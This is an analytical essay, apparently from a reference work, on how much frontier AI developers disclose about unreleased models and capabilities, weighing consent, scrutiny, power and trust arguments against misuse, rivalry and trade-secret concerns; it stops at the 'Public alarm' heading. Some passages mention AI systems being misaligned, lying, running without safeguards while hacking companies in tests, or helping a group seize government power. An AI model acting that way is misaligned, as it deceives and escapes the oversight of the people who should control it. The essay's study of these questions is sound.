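# Secrecy about frontier AI capabilities, public trust and democratic acceptance of AI

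## What is kept secret about frontier AI, and what trust and acceptance mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not they have been released. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each company largely decides what to tell outsiders about a model's capabilities, which are the things it can do, such as find flaws in software or prove theorems. Secrecy about frontier AI is the deliberate withholding of this information. People may be less willing to accept AI if its makers hide their most capable models. Secrecy also limits democratic debate, because voters cannot discuss models or capabilities they do not know exist.

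By late 2026, the gap between the models AI companies had and the ones they sold had become a public issue. In November, Madison Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm*, published by the news site Axios, that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Her sources were more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the debates inside the companies. They said that many employees no longer believed these models could be safe to release, and that staff were arguing over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some staff questioned whether to train new ones at all.

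Some of the evidence was already public. A mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased research version of the company's model, Claude, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Outsiders could therefore be confident that stronger models existed. But to learn how much stronger they were, and what else they were better at, outsiders depended mostly on what the companies chose to show and on anonymous sources.

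Both companies replied to Mills. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of a model, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. In the replies Mills reports, neither company disputed that the gap exists.

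### Internal deployment and the release gap

Developers use some models internally without releasing them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, prefer to include any model that does privileged work inside a company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if outsiders can also use it. Anthropic's staff use its Mythos 5 model heavily, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), but invited outside organisations also have access, so it meets only the second definition. The wider definition is better suited to a question about public knowledge, because outsiders with access to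 Mythos 5 still cannot see what Anthropic's staff do with it.

A model used inside the company may also behave differently from the version customers get. Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests and add filters, but they can run a model in-house before doing either. Researchers sometimes work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request. An internal model may also have permissions that no customer's copy has, such as permission to change the company's code or help train its successor. Stix and colleagues, writing in April 2025, had to present much of this as plausible rather than known because there was no public evidence of what internal models could access. This is an example of opacity, which means that outsiders cannot find out what a system does, whether or not anyone is hiding it.

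*The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, accepts that months of in-house testing and refinement are good, but argues that companies also have a commercial motive to keep models internal, which grows with capability. A model that speeds up a company's own research would do the same for any rival able to buy access to it. The commentary suggests that the gap between internal and public models could widen for this reason, and that some important systems might never be released to the public. It also describes the delay as a useful "adaptation buffer", during which security firms, for example, could use the newest models to find and patch software flaws before attackers have anything as good.

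Their opening example was a mathematics model that OpenAI built in the summer of 2025. That July, Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that the model had solved five of the six problems at the year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Three former medallists graded each proof independently, and the model's total of 35 points out of 42 was enough for a gold medal. Roughly one in ten human contestants receive gold, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad*. Wei also wrote in the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison copied to his weblog, that OpenAI did not plan to release anything this good at mathematics "for several months".

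In the meantime outsiders could do little to check the result, although an earlier OpenAI claim gave them reason to want to. According to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*, OpenAI had said its o3 model scored over 25% on a set of hard mathematics problems, but the model got about 10% when the independent institute Epoch AI ran its own test.

OpenAI did announce the Olympiad model's capability, though it held back the product. The delay between a capability's existence and its announcement is thus distinct from the longer delay before its release, and the public is unaware of the capability only during the shorter one. Most of the available figures are for the delay before release. Stix and colleagues found that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and that it finished Voice Engine, a speech generator, in late 2022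 and made it public in early 2024. The delay for GPT-5 is known only to be at least four weeks, because outside testers received it that long before its release in August 2025, according to the blogger miclchen's tally in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, April 2026) states that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before telling the public about it. Anthropic then withheld the model from general release because of its hacking skills, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, April 2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months typically pass between when a frontier capability first exists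 and when it is announced. He labels the figure a guess and shows no data behind it. The essay had also been in his drafts for a year, so the figure may describe an earlier and slower industry.

### Five things that can be secret

The term "secret model" is imprecise because a company can disclose some facts about a model and withhold others. The public's position varies considerably from case to case.

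Sometimes the public does not know that a model exists. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that its staff were making heavy use of a model it called "Model 2", which it had no plans to release. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's rating of it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains without intending to release them. This suggests that at any given time Anthropic has models that nobody outside the company has heard of, though it makes Model 2 weak evidence of a plan to hoard the best ones.

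In other cases, the public knows that a model exists, but its capabilities are undisclosed or disclosed only to some people. Disclosure here means giving out information about a model, whether to everyone or to a limited group such as a regulator. When the US government asked OpenAI in June 2026 to limit the release of its next model, the White House already knew what the model could do, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The developer may not know either, and a disclosure rule cannot make a company report a measurement it does not have. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than before, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

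Some evidence from safety assessments is kept secret. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, extensive non-public data so that it could judge how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted material. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning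 threshold. Readers of the assessment can see its conclusions but not most of the evidence, so they have to decide whether to trust METR.

A test score also means little to someone who does not know the test conditions, such as whether the model had internet access or whether its safeguards were on. In July 2026 Anthropic said that Claude models which had hacked three companies during testing were running without the safety monitoring that it applies to public versions. OpenAI said that safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in a test in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, quoted by Gioino (2026) in *'We can't trust them completely'*, inferred from these incidents that the evaluations companies publish may not represent how they actually use their models. The companies' statements also confirm part of what Stix and colleagues could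 only suppose a year earlier, that models inside the companies sometimes run with weaker safeguards than public versions.

Finally, a company can release a product with limits built in. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest abilities in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The security blog rud.is (2026) explains that Anthropic's Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with more filters to block dangerous requests. Both companies disclosed these limits. If they hadn't, a user who got a poor answer could not have known whether the model lacked the ability or the developer had blocked it.

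### Trust, trustworthiness, acceptance and consent

People on all sides of this debate often mean different things by "public trust". Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a company, government or technology without checking it. Trustworthiness is being honest, competent and reliable, whether or not anybody believes it. Acceptance is willingness to live with a technology and the policies that allow it; pollsters measure it by asking about comfort, support or opposition. Democratic consent is the informed agreement that people give through public debate and elected institutions.

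Suppose a city replaces the staff of its benefits helpline with an AI model. One resident calls every week, because there is no other way to reach the office, and checks each answer against the printed rules. She uses the service without trusting it. Her neighbour relies on whatever it tells him, although one answer in ten is wrong, so he trusts a service that is not trustworthy. A third resident tells a pollster that he is comfortable with AI in city services, unaware that the helpline already uses it. His answer counts as acceptance, but he has not consented to the change. If the council had published the plan, debated it and put it to a vote, the city would have had democratic consent even if the first resident still disliked the helpline.

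These terms are even harder to apply to unreleased models. Nobody outside Anthropic can try Model 2 to see whether it is reliable, so people can only place their trust in Anthropic, or in a go-between such as METR that has seen more than the public has. Heavy use of chatbots does not show that people accept what happens inside the companies, since most users have probably never heard of internal deployment. Polls that find distrust of AI companies do not show that secrecy is the cause, since respondents may be thinking of jobs or privacy.

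### Three claims about secrecy

Arguments for more openness tend to run together three claims that need different kinds of support.

One claim is that secrecy lowers trust. This can only be true of secrecy that people know about or suspect. Testing the claim means comparing people who learn that a company is withholding something with similar people who do not, or measuring opinion before and after a secret is exposed. Charnock and colleagues argue, conversely, that developers who disclose how they use internal models can earn more trust than those who say nothing, partly because others can check later statements against the disclosure. This is plausible, but evidence is needed on whether the public notices such disclosures or responds to them.

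A separate claim is that knowing what AI can do makes people more accepting of it. People might resent secrecy and still like AI less once they learned what had been kept secret. A company that announces a model able to find thousands of software flaws gives people reason for both admiration and fear. Kokotajlo expects the leaders of AI projects to hide their most powerful systems partly because they fear a public backlash. If that is their motive, they think this claim is false.

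The remaining claim is that developers have a duty to disclose information to the public, whatever the effect on opinion. Polls cannot settle this claim, because the duty could exist even if most people did not want to read about frontier models, much as a listed company owes its shareholders accurate accounts that few of them read. Evidence still bears on how far such a duty would extend, because disclosure carries risks. Details of a dangerous capability may help attackers, and details of research methods may speed up Anthropic's rivals, as the company told METR.

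## The case for telling the public what AI can do

People who want AI developers to tell the public about their strongest models make four main arguments. The consent argument is that people cannot agree to something they do not know about. The scrutiny argument is that more outsiders find more errors. The power argument is that a secret lead in AI would let a few people dominate everyone else. The trust argument is that the public reacts worse to discovering a secret than to being told early. Advocates often use several of these arguments at once, but one can be wrong even if the others are right.

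### Kokotajlo's change of mind

Daniel Kokotajlo used to oppose telling the public what AI can do, but he argued for it in an April 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project. He thought there was a good chance that someone would train an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as an AI system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task, before the end of the decade. He also thought that, by default, its existence would be a closely guarded secret for some months.

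Some of Kokotajlo's reasons are practical. Companies would tighten their security and wall off teams from one another. AI would also do more of the research, so fewer people would need to know than in earlier secret projects such as Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine for China. Leaders would also want secrecy because they would fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder, and opponents getting the project slowed or shut down. Kokotajlo still expected them to tell the White House, because a president who heard about the project from a whistleblower might stop it, while one who already shared the secret would regard the whistleblower as a traitor.

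Under these conditions, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was aligned, meaning it had the goals its developers intended. An equally small group of executives and officials would make the final decisions, such as whether the AI may lie for a good cause and whose side it should take if the company and the government disagreed. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a misaligned system that the people in charge believed to be aligned.

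He had once thought openness was more dangerous than secrecy, because announcing milestones would make rivals speed up and the winner would be someone who cut corners on safety or used AGI to seize power. He changed his mind partly because he came to think that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that the Chinese government would find out what was happening whether or not the American public did. He notes that the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

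He also decided that his view of openness had been too simple. A company can publish a model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run it, or tell outsiders nothing, but there are options in between. He now favours one in which the public knows what the latest systems can do and can criticise the people in charge, scientists can study the models, and terrorists cannot get the weights. His last reason is that he now expects even good people would be tempted to abuse the power AGI gave them. He used to believe that the best protection against bad people seizing power with AGI was for good people to build it first. But those good people might fear a trial for reckless decisions they had made while building it, and ask their AI how to avoid one.

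Kokotajlo writes that he is not confident in all this, and even less confident in his specific proposals for disclosure. He bases his case for openness on scrutiny and power, and does not predict that openness would make AI more popular.

### Consent

The consent argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Decisions about AI that will change how people live need democratic consent.
2. People cannot agree to something without knowing the main facts about it.
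3. What frontier models can do is one of the main facts.
4. Therefore those who know what the models can do should tell the public.

Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later advised the White House on AI, defended the second premise in a joint article. According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, they wrote that deliberative regulation is "simply impossible" if the public and many experts "have no idea what is being built". Kwon (2025) argues in *Democracy in the Dark* that without this knowledge, power gathers in a technical elite, while everyone else has to "blindly accept or reject outcomes they don't understand".

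Telling the public what AI can do does not require much technical detail. A patient can consent to an operation without being able to perform it. If a model can break into most corporate networks, voters would need to know that it can, but not how.

Immanuel Kant gave a more general argument against certain secrets in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He wrote that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is "incompatible with publicity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains this as a hypothetical test, in which one imagines announcing the principle and asks whether a rational public could accept it. In Kant's own examples, a principle fails if announcing it would defeat its purpose. The test does not require people to publish everything they do. Announcing the date of a raid on the mafia would defeat the raid, but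 keeping the date secret is not unjust, and the police can openly defend a general policy of surprise raids.

Whether an AI secret passes this test depends on the reason for it. If a company hides a capability because it expects that people would demand a halt if they knew, it could not announce that principle without provoking the demand. But a company that withholds instructions for attacking hospital computers can say what it is doing, and most people will approve. The test therefore counts against the secrecy Kokotajlo predicts, where leaders hide a system to avoid being stopped, but not against all secrecy.

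It is not obvious, though, why a principle that fails when announced must be unjust. The encyclopedia suggests an answer from the philosopher David Luban, which is that failure is a sign of injustice only if it happens at least partly for morally justifiable reasons. A developer could therefore defend its secrecy by saying that the public would simply panic. But a developer that never tells anyone is the sole judge of whether the public's objections would have been good ones, and it has an obvious interest in how that question is decided.

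The philosopher Sissela Bok was more sympathetic to secrecy in her book *Secrets*, published in the early 1980s. *To Tell Or Not to Tell* (King, 1983), a review of the book, explains that Bok considered lying wrong unless someone can justify it but made no such presumption against secrets, because people need them to protect their identities and form plans. She was stricter about secrecy in public life because it gives power to those who keep the secrets. Where the state or the military must keep secrets, she wanted constant public discussion of which kinds of information they may withhold. This is close to what philosophers call second-order publicity.

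Bok later gave a further reason to limit secrecy in a late-1980s television interview, Bill Moyers's *Sissela Bok*. She listed four moral principles that nations could share: avoiding violence, avoiding lies, keeping promises and constraining secrecy. The last protects the other three, because without it "all the other things can go on and we don't even know". On this view, the public needs information even about a company that is behaving well, because it can't otherwise tell that company from one that is behaving badly.

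Most of the theory behind a right to know concerns governments. The economist Joseph Stiglitz argued in the late 1990s that citizens of a democracy have a basic right to know what their government is doing and why. *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* considers democratic citizenship as a ground for that right and argues that the same ground also limits it, so the state may keep some secrets. An AI company is not a government, and its managers can reasonably say that they owe voters no more than other firms do. Kwon answers that citizens need enough information to shape "the forces governing their lives", whoever controls them. This is more convincing for some capabilities than for others. A model's ability to write better advertisements does not need public consent, but a model that could disable a power grid affects people who never chose to deal with the company.

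Some philosophers would reject the first premise. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick judged acts by their effects on general happiness and concluded that it can be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly. Anyone who agrees with him will want to know whether disclosure has good results before supporting it. For everyone else, the consent argument does not depend on whether disclosure makes AI more popular. If people learned what the models could do and voted to restrict them, the argument's defenders would still have the informed decision they wanted.

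### Scrutiny

The scrutiny argument depends on facts about error rather than facts about opinion:

1. Developers make mistakes when they judge the safety of their own models, and they have commercial reasons to overlook problems.
2. Outsiders who can see the evidence will catch some mistakes that insiders miss.
3. Some of the mistakes could do serious harm.
4. Therefore developers should show outsiders what their models can do and how they tested them.

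Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, told Transformer that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". Another reason for the first premise is Bok's view, reported by King, that secretive groups which shut out outside criticism tend to develop an inflated sense of their own importance and seriously skewed judgment.

There is some evidence for the second premise, but not much. Transformer points out that OpenAI's tests failed to catch an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and suggests that outside experts might have spotted it, but this is speculation. A better example in the same article is an independent analysis of OpenAI's published tests for biological risk. Its author could not tell from them whether the o1-preview model met OpenAI's own definition of "high risk", and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Epoch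 AI, another outsider, corrected the public account of OpenAI's o3 by retesting it. In all of these cases, the company had already released the model or published something about it. There are no examples from models kept secret because outsiders cannot check a model they have never heard of, which is the defenders' complaint.

Kokotajlo estimates that his proposals would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking developers' safety arguments and looking for misalignment. He doesn't show how he got these numbers, and more people may not find proportionally more errors. But his basic point holds even if the increase is much smaller, because the starting number is a few dozen people.

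Telling only experts, under a confidentiality agreement, would bring in most of the useful scrutiny with less risk than telling the public. But experts who cannot publish their evidence can only ask the public to take their word, as METR had to do after Anthropic's redactions. People outside the field also need time to prepare. Transformer argues that if a company learns its model can explain new routes to biological weapons, biosecurity experts and officials must hear of it immediately. Wildeford goes further and wants the company to tell the public closer to when it notices the capability. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety results, so for a time outsiders did not know whether Google had tested the model at all.

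### Power

Kokotajlo's other main argument concerns what the holders of a secret AGI could do to everyone else:

1. A sufficiently capable AI would give the people who control it a large advantage over other companies, legislatures and courts.
2. Other people cannot organise to check an advantage that they do not know about.
3. No small group should have unchecked power, whatever its intentions.
4. Therefore the public should know about such a system while there is still time to act.

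The most extreme outcome he describes is a group training its AI to help it take over the US government. He presents this as a tail risk and claims only that it becomes less likely if the rest of society knows what is happening.

Critics have disputed the first premise. In *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a sceptic doubts that any developer could jump suddenly ahead in secret, because such a valuable technology should attract heavy competition. A commenter on the forum copy of the AI Futures Project essay argues that progress is so predictable that outsiders can guess what a company nine months ahead has achieved. But AI developers have surprised outsiders, and a guess that a system probably exists is a poor basis for a court case or a congressional hearing.

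Another commenter argues that telling people would change very little, because whoever sets the AI's goals holds the power, and knowing about it does not give that power to anyone else. The president may take control if the developers inform him or her, but if they inform everyone, a whole population still has no reliable way to decide what the goals should be. Kant's test has a similar weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the stronger a despot is, the more of his plans he can safely announce.

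This objection is strongest once a system exists and nobody can resist it. It is much weaker earlier, when a legislature can still pass a law, a court can issue an order and employees can refuse to cooperate. The power argument is therefore a case for early disclosure. It also depends slightly on public opinion, because enough people must care about concentrated power to do something about it, even if they don't like or trust AI.

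### Trust

The trust argument is the only one of the four that stands or falls with public attitudes:

1. The public will eventually find out about important secrets.
2. People react more angrily to a secret they discover than to the same facts told early.
3. Developers and governments need the public's tolerance if AI is to be widely used.
4. Therefore they should be candid from the start.

Kwon cites the 2008 financial crisis as a precedent. Few people understood the mortgage-backed securities and risk models that contributed to it, and after the crash lawmakers passed sweeping reforms that many in finance considered too restrictive. He concludes that secrecy invites "backlash and overcorrection". However, the example does not isolate the effect of secrecy. The securities were more opaque than secret, and people lost their homes and jobs, which would have made them angry even if every bank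 had published its models.

Bok supports the first premise with a qualification. She told Moyers that governments were finding secrets harder to keep, but could still keep them long enough to do "a terrible amount of harm". Her comments on Oliver North, the White House aide who admitted deceiving Congress about secret arms sales to Iran, complicate the second premise. Many Americans treated North as a hero. Bok thought they identified with him rather than with the people he had deceived, because they cared little about lies to Iranians or to an unpopular Congress. By the same reasoning, the public might forgive an AI company more easily for hiding a model from a foreign rival than for hiding one from the workers it was about to replace.

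The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham made a more demanding version of the argument. Novak (2025) describes his view that publishing parliamentary debates compels members to do their duty, and that this guarantees the people's trust and their consent to laws. In this version, openness earns trust by improving conduct, so a company that published everything without changing its conduct would have no reason to expect the same result.

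### Do rivals learn the secrets anyway?

Kokotajlo changed his mind largely because he thinks secrecy keeps information from the public but not from rivals. In an interview about his forecasts, he told Luisa Rodriguez it was "quite plausible" that China would steal the weights of a leading American model. In his essay he also says that company leaders and officials tend to exaggerate the cost of openness. From a published list of capabilities, the Chinese government would mostly learn what its spies already know, and a published safety argument would not help it build anything.

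The premise is weaker for other rivals. A commenter on the AI Futures Project essay doubts that American companies spy on one another as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Full disclosure could speed up those companies by pointing them towards the right research, helping them raise money and letting them train their own models on a leading company's model outputs. Anthropic's redaction of METR's evidence suggests that it also thinks competitors do not know everything. Criminal groups and poorer states may not have good spies either, and Kokotajlo concedes that some bad actors would learn things sooner.

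Another commenter answers that people in the industry and investors already know roughly what is happening. The public hears the same rumours but has no credible source for them, so they are easy to dismiss as hype. If that is right, confirming a capability would inform voters much more than competitors. It would still help competitors, because a company that knows a result is possible can invest in it with more confidence. How much this would speed them up is unknown, and is probably the main factual disagreement between the two sides.

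Secrecy may also speed up the race. Bok (1985), in *Secrets and Deception*, described a spiral in which one nation's secrecy breeds distrust in its adversary, which then arms further and becomes more secretive itself. She was writing about armies, but an AI developer that does not know how far its rivals have got may also assume the worst. According to *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz made the bolder claim in 1989 that secrecy in technology does more harm than good in the long run, even between adversaries. If he was right, openness would be worth having even when secrets can be kept. But a frontier developer may care more about the next six months, when a secret can be very valuable.

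### Would the public use what it is told?

Experience with freedom of information laws gives reason to doubt the case for disclosure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in many countries few citizens know about these laws, and that people request official documents less often than one might expect. Civil servants who know that someone may read their files can also move sensitive discussions from paper to conversation, and AI developers might do the same.

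Defenders reply that a small number of active readers can be enough. Stiglitz cites Amartya Sen's argument that famines do not occur in countries with a free press. People starve because the poor cannot get food, even when there is enough overall, and once newspapers report this, a government cannot be seen to do nothing. Most citizens never investigate the food supply themselves. The comparison with AI is imperfect, since a famine is easy to see and photograph, while a dangerous capability may appear only as a test score. Kwon proposes publishing at two levels, as listed companies do, with technical reports for experts and plain summaries for everyone else.

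Public attention could also do harm. One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay, sympathetic to more transparency, estimated a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would make spending on safety worse, because companies might spend on public relations and lawyers instead. This is one person's guess, but the risk is relevant to the arguments about scrutiny and power.

This problem weakens the consent argument less, because people who decline to read about AI have at least had the choice. But the argument requires that what people learn can affect what happens. Kokotajlo admits that under his own proposals "the same tiny group of biased people" would still make the important decisions, though a wider range of people would join the conversation. That would greatly improve scrutiny, but it would not amount to democratic consent unless elected institutions could also say no.

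## The case for keeping some capabilities secret

Few people think AI developers should keep everything about their strongest models secret, but there is a serious case for hiding particular things, based on four worries. A description of a capability could help someone misuse it, announcements could speed up competitors and hostile states, companies could lose research they paid for, and the public could panic. Each worry is a reason to hide different information. An attacker or a rival learns little from the fact that a model exists, somewhat more from its test scores, and a great deal from the method behind a result. A developer may therefore have a good reason to hide the method without having one to hide that the model exists.

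### The cryptography case of December 2026

Cryptography is the mathematics that protects bank logins, private messages and most other internet traffic. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI researchers testing unreleased models separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes talks between AI companies and the US government that began in the summer and stayed secret for months. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking and eavesdropping agency, that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things,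 that China might steal it.

VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all of the companies paused, but two people told Reuters that all three had, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. One of them said Anthropic paused in October. They also said the NSA was considering stricter rules, including requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and giving the agency the first look at any significant finding.

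On 2 December, the NSA and two other government offices responsible for cybersecurity announced in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also urged the owners of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Paoletto noted in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the agency did not specify which systems the discoveries affected or exactly what the companies had found.

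Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own account three days later in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the main post-quantum standards. They also said they would finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, compressing several years' work into months. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They were withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries, and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

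The statement does not mention the NSA's request or any pause, but it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser for the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If Reuters' sources are right, both companies had slowed such research by then. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast broadcast the next day that the government was right to make the decisions about this kind of research, including "who sees what when".

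*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues for care in publishing discoveries but against slowing research. Goldwasser wants researchers who find a threat to a system in use to coordinate with the government and other cryptographers, so that there is time to assess and fix the problem. People have reason to trust a cryptographic system only after many experts have tried and failed to break it, so less research would give them less reason for trust. She also doubts that anyone can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a handful of companies. Goldwasser co-founded a firm that sells encryption products, which Fortune disclosed beside the article.

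Two of the companies independently found weaknesses within months, which supports her last point. The NSA's best reply is that a discovery cannot be stolen before anyone has made it. If models find weaknesses faster than the world can replace its cryptography, each new finding is another secret to guard, and the companies guarding it are largely responsible for their own security. Whether a pause helps then depends on how far behind foreign laboratories are, which outsiders cannot tell and the NSA may not know.

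### Misuse

The misuse argument is most convincing when applied to methods, because any reader can use published instructions for a working attack, and the publisher cannot take them back. A test score is much less useful to a criminal. It shows roughly how good a model is at hacking, but a criminal without access to the model can do little with that knowledge, except perhaps decide that the model is worth stealing. Anthropic announced the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview while withholding the model.

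Whether to disclose which system is at risk is a harder question than whether to disclose the method or the score. If a company names the cryptographic system that its model has weakened, defenders know what to replace first, but attackers also know where to look. Withholding the name does not fully solve the problem, because useful advice also gives clues to it. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how the maintainer of a respected cryptographic library studied which systems the NSA's guidance singled out and made an educated guess about the hidden discovery. The government could have prevented such guesses only by giving vaguer advice, which would have been less useful to the people it was trying to protect.

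Secrecy about a weakness also needs an end date. A software company can often fix an ordinary flaw within weeks, after which the finder can safely publish the details. Cryptography is built into so many products that replacing it takes years, so a method for breaking it has to stay secret for longer. But the reason for secrecy ends once most users have moved to something safer.

Governments have applied this argument too broadly before. In 2004 the US Department of Homeland Security urged regulators to keep reports of network outages secret, for fear of giving terrorists a "virtual road map" to critical infrastructure. *The Non-Security of Secrecy* (2004), by the security expert Bruce Schneier, discusses the episode and says that secrecy usually contributes only to a false sense of security. Hiding a weakness doesn't remove it, and gives its owner less reason to fix it quickly. In December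 2026 the US government partly avoided this problem by telling everyone to upgrade while keeping the detailed reasons secret.

### Rivalry

Officials who worry about China and executives who worry about competitors both argue that news of a breakthrough helps whoever is behind. They are often talking about two different risks. One is theft, the fear VandeHei reported. A company can prevent theft by protecting its computers and vetting its staff while still telling the public roughly what its models can do. The other risk is that the announcement itself helps a rival.

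The details most useful to a rival are the techniques a company used, how much computing power they took and how quickly they worked. This may be why Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the exact timing of their discoveries, though neither gave a reason. Knowing that a company succeeded can also encourage a rival to invest, and a laboratory that already has a strong model may need to know little else. The risk of helping rivals can therefore justify hiding that a capability exists in cases where the risk of misuse cannot.

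Even so, on 2 December the US government told every foreign intelligence service that the weaknesses existed. According to VandeHei, it did so sooner than the companies had expected. Officials evidently judged that the warning would help defenders more than rivals. They might well have stayed silent about a capability that was of no use to defenders, such as a faster way to train models.

Between companies, the argument for secrecy depends on who is ahead. If the leading developer spends more on safety than its pursuers do, anything that helps them catch up puts pressure on the leader to cut that spending and gives more capable models to less careful people. If the leader is the reckless one, it would be better for its secrets to get out. But every developer can claim to be the careful one, and outsiders need some of the withheld information to check. Secrecy between rivals also has no natural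 end comparable to the day when users have finished upgrading, because the company or country that is ahead will have the same reason for silence next year.

### Commercial secrets

Trade-secret law protects certain kinds of secret, economically valuable information against improper use or disclosure, as Hrdy (2025) summarises in *Trade Secrets and Artificial Intelligence*. The usual justification is that a company will not spend heavily on a new technique if its competitors can copy it for nothing. For a frontier developer, the information worth protecting is mostly its data, training methods and code.

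Test scores and the existence of a model are rarely secrets of this kind, since companies publish both to attract customers. The exception is a model that a company keeps in-house to speed up its own research. Competitors who knew how much the model helps, and with what, could learn where to invest. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's evidence.

Legal scholars disagree about how much protection the methods behind AI models need. In *Artificial Intelligence, Trade Secrets, and the Challenge of Transparency*, Villasenor argues that designers should be able to hold trade secrets even in algorithms whose workings they cannot explain. But he opposes the broadest version of this right, and thinks owners can make the disclosures regulators require while protecting their intellectual property. In *Trade Secrets with Secrets*, Levine suggests that disclosure may harm AI companies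 less than other firms. Publishing the formula for a drilling fluid reveals the whole secret, whereas information about an AI model may let outsiders test it and compare it with others without necessarily revealing how it works.

Protecting commercial secrets is a reason to keep information from competitors, but not necessarily from the government. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the European Union's AI Act for failing to distinguish between publishing information and giving it to a regulator in confidence. Publication can let rivals reverse-engineer a system. Confidential disclosure carries much less of that risk, so a company needs another reason to refuse it.

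US law treats trade secrets as property, and the Fifth Amendment restricts the government's power to take property. Lawfare warns that a company could challenge a law forcing it to publish trade secrets if it had invested because it reasonably expected them to stay protected. Several US bills would have required developers to publish safety plans but let them redact any trade secret, however relevant to safety. That unconditional promise of protection might have given companies stronger grounds to resist stricter laws later.

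One response is to write exemptions into trade-secret law for information of great public interest. Keller and Aplin (2026), in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, reject this solution, though they agree that the public has a right to know about AI and that there are good democratic and economic reasons to make that right effective, even for people with no technical knowledge. They expect exemptions to create uncertainty, cover too much, and work badly in practice. They would rather leave such exemptions out of the law and give a role to third parties and public-interest stewards. For example, an independent body might examine a company's confidential records and tell the public what they imply.

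This would suit frontier AI fairly well, since voters rarely need the technical details. It is weakest when the steward and the company disagree about what to publish. In METR's assessment, Anthropic made the final decision on redactions. A steward without legal power to overrule the company would be in the same position.

### Public alarm

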